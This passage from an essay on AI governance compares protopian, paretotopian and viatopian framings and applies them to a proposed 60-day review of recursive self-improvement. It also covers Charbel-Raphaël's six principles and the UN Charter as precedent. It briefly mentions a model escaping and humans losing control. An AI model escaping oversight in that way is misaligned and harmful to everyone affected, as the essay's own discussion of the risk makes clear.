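| **Authority:** who decides, and can anyone remove them? | Whoever chooses the measurements has great influence, and Kelly doesn't say who that should be. | The parties strong enough to wreck a deal decide, and weaker people may have no way to replace them. | MacAskill's list doesn't settle this, so planners must add their own safeguards against a single ruler. |

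Each framing has a weakness. Protopia does best on knowledge and worst where a mistake would be permanent. Paretotopia is the strictest about leaving nobody worse off, but it depends on the powerful keeping their promises. Viatopia is the only one designed to account for lock-in, but it relies on living people trusting somebody's judgement about the distant future.

### Whether every direction has a destination

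A more general objection applies to all three answers in the first row. To say that society is moving in a good direction, you need a standard of "better". If that standard could rank every possible society, at least one would come top, and it would be a utopia even if nobody had described it.

Focusing on processes has the same difficulty, because a society where power is widely spread, better arguments win and many futures stay open is itself an ideal society, at least in its institutions. On this view, the planner has only moved the destination from how people live to how they decide. Planners could be as intolerant about how people decide as utopians were about how people live. A believer who thinks scripture has already settled how to live won't see endless debate as neutral, and may dislike being told to keep an open mind.

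MacAskill's description of viatopia as a "north star" suggests a reply. A north star gives people a direction without being their destination. They do have to agree on that direction, but it still leaves many destinations open to them.

A standard can also be partial, ranking some pairs of societies and leaving others unranked. Most people who fear full recursive self-improvement would prefer a 60-day wait with an auditor to the same wait without one. They might not agree on whether either is better than a ten-year ban. A ranking with gaps doesn't have to put any one society at the top.

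A standard that fixes only a few choices also rules out much less than a blueprint. If a society is defined by twenty choices with two options each, there are 1,048,576 possible societies. A blueprint fixes all twenty choices and permits only one society. A standard that fixes only three, say that people can remove their rulers, that they can leave, and that nobody may build a weapon able to kill everyone, permits 131,072. If one of the three turns out to be a mistake, people can change it without redesigning the rest.

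This reply succeeds for the first 60 days of Amodei's wait. A socialist who wants the state to own AI companies could support the rule. So could a libertarian who wants the state to leave those companies alone afterwards, and a monk who would rather nobody built superintelligence. They don't need to discuss the ideal society, and lawmakers can repeal the rule if the wait proves useless.

The reply begins to fail when the agency has to decide whether to let a model proceed. Lifland would hold back dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. Someone who cares most about the distant future might wait thirty years to cut the risk by one percentage point, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today might refuse. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about waiting, because they want different futures. Amodei's law would let the government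 block an "unacceptable" risk, and Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are hard to avoid because people know so little about assessing such risks. An official who makes such a call relies on some idea of what the future is worth, whether or not the law mentions it.

People also can't revise a standard after a permanent step has taken away their power to act on the revision. If the agency allows full recursive self-improvement and humans lose control, they won't be able to change the safety rules, even if those rules were meant to be provisional. Even a society that means to stay open needs at least one settled rule, so the charge that some kind of destination remains is correct, though that destination need not be as detailed as a blueprint. Planners should state openly whatever they mean to make permanent, because other people won't be able to refuse it later.

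### Using the three together

If each framing fails in a different place, combining them is one option. Charbel-Raphaël, responding to MacAskill's idea, doubts that any single framework is best and suggests three parts. Small and medium-sized communities would try out their own visions of a good life. A "protopia budget" would pay for work on the most pressing problems, which research would identify. Viatopia would supply a shared culture, with a common aim that motivates people without fixing a destination.

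The first part, applied to the wait, might let companies try different ways of testing a model and compare what they find. It shouldn't let them skip the wait, because an escaped model can harm everyone. The budget could pay for independent testers, which would also address some of Sacks's concern about costs. Some of the money would have to be set aside for dangers that never look urgent, or all of it would go to this year's complaints.

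Charbel-Raphaël regards the shared aim as the hardest part, since common values usually come from history rather than design. The suggested starting point is six principles that any organisation building superintelligence should sign: keep options open, spread power, make systems correctable, protect people's ability to reflect, minimise the risk of catastrophe and share the abundance. Drexler's idea appears mainly in the last. Most people could accept the list, partly because it doesn't say what to do when two principles conflict. For example, an agency strong enough to stop every dangerous training run would make catastrophe less likely but would also concentrate power. The list gives existential harm priority over short-term gain, but that doesn't resolve this conflict, because an agency that can't be removed may pose a danger as lasting as the one it prevents.

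The framings combine better if each is used for a different purpose. A viatopian test could come first and rule out any version of the law that gave one group permanent control or let companies take a permanent step without review. Paretotopian bargaining could then settle the terms among the remaining versions, including who pays and what China receives. Protopian trials could adjust the number of days. Because the viatopian test comes first, a popular deal couldn't exempt a version of the law from it. But this order leaves open who applies the test, and a planner who claims to see permanent dangers that others miss could use it to overrule everyone else. Opponents should therefore be able to demand the planner's reasons and appeal to someone outside the agency.

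Signatures would not be enough either. The leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but by early December VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws and no real enforcement. Charbel-Raphaël points to the United Nations Charter, which fifty countries signed in San Francisco in June 1945, as proof that countries can agree on common principles without becoming alike. To get the strongest countries to join, the others let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto its decisions and any amendment to the Charter. Many governments have since wanted to change this arrangement, but they still need the consent of all five.
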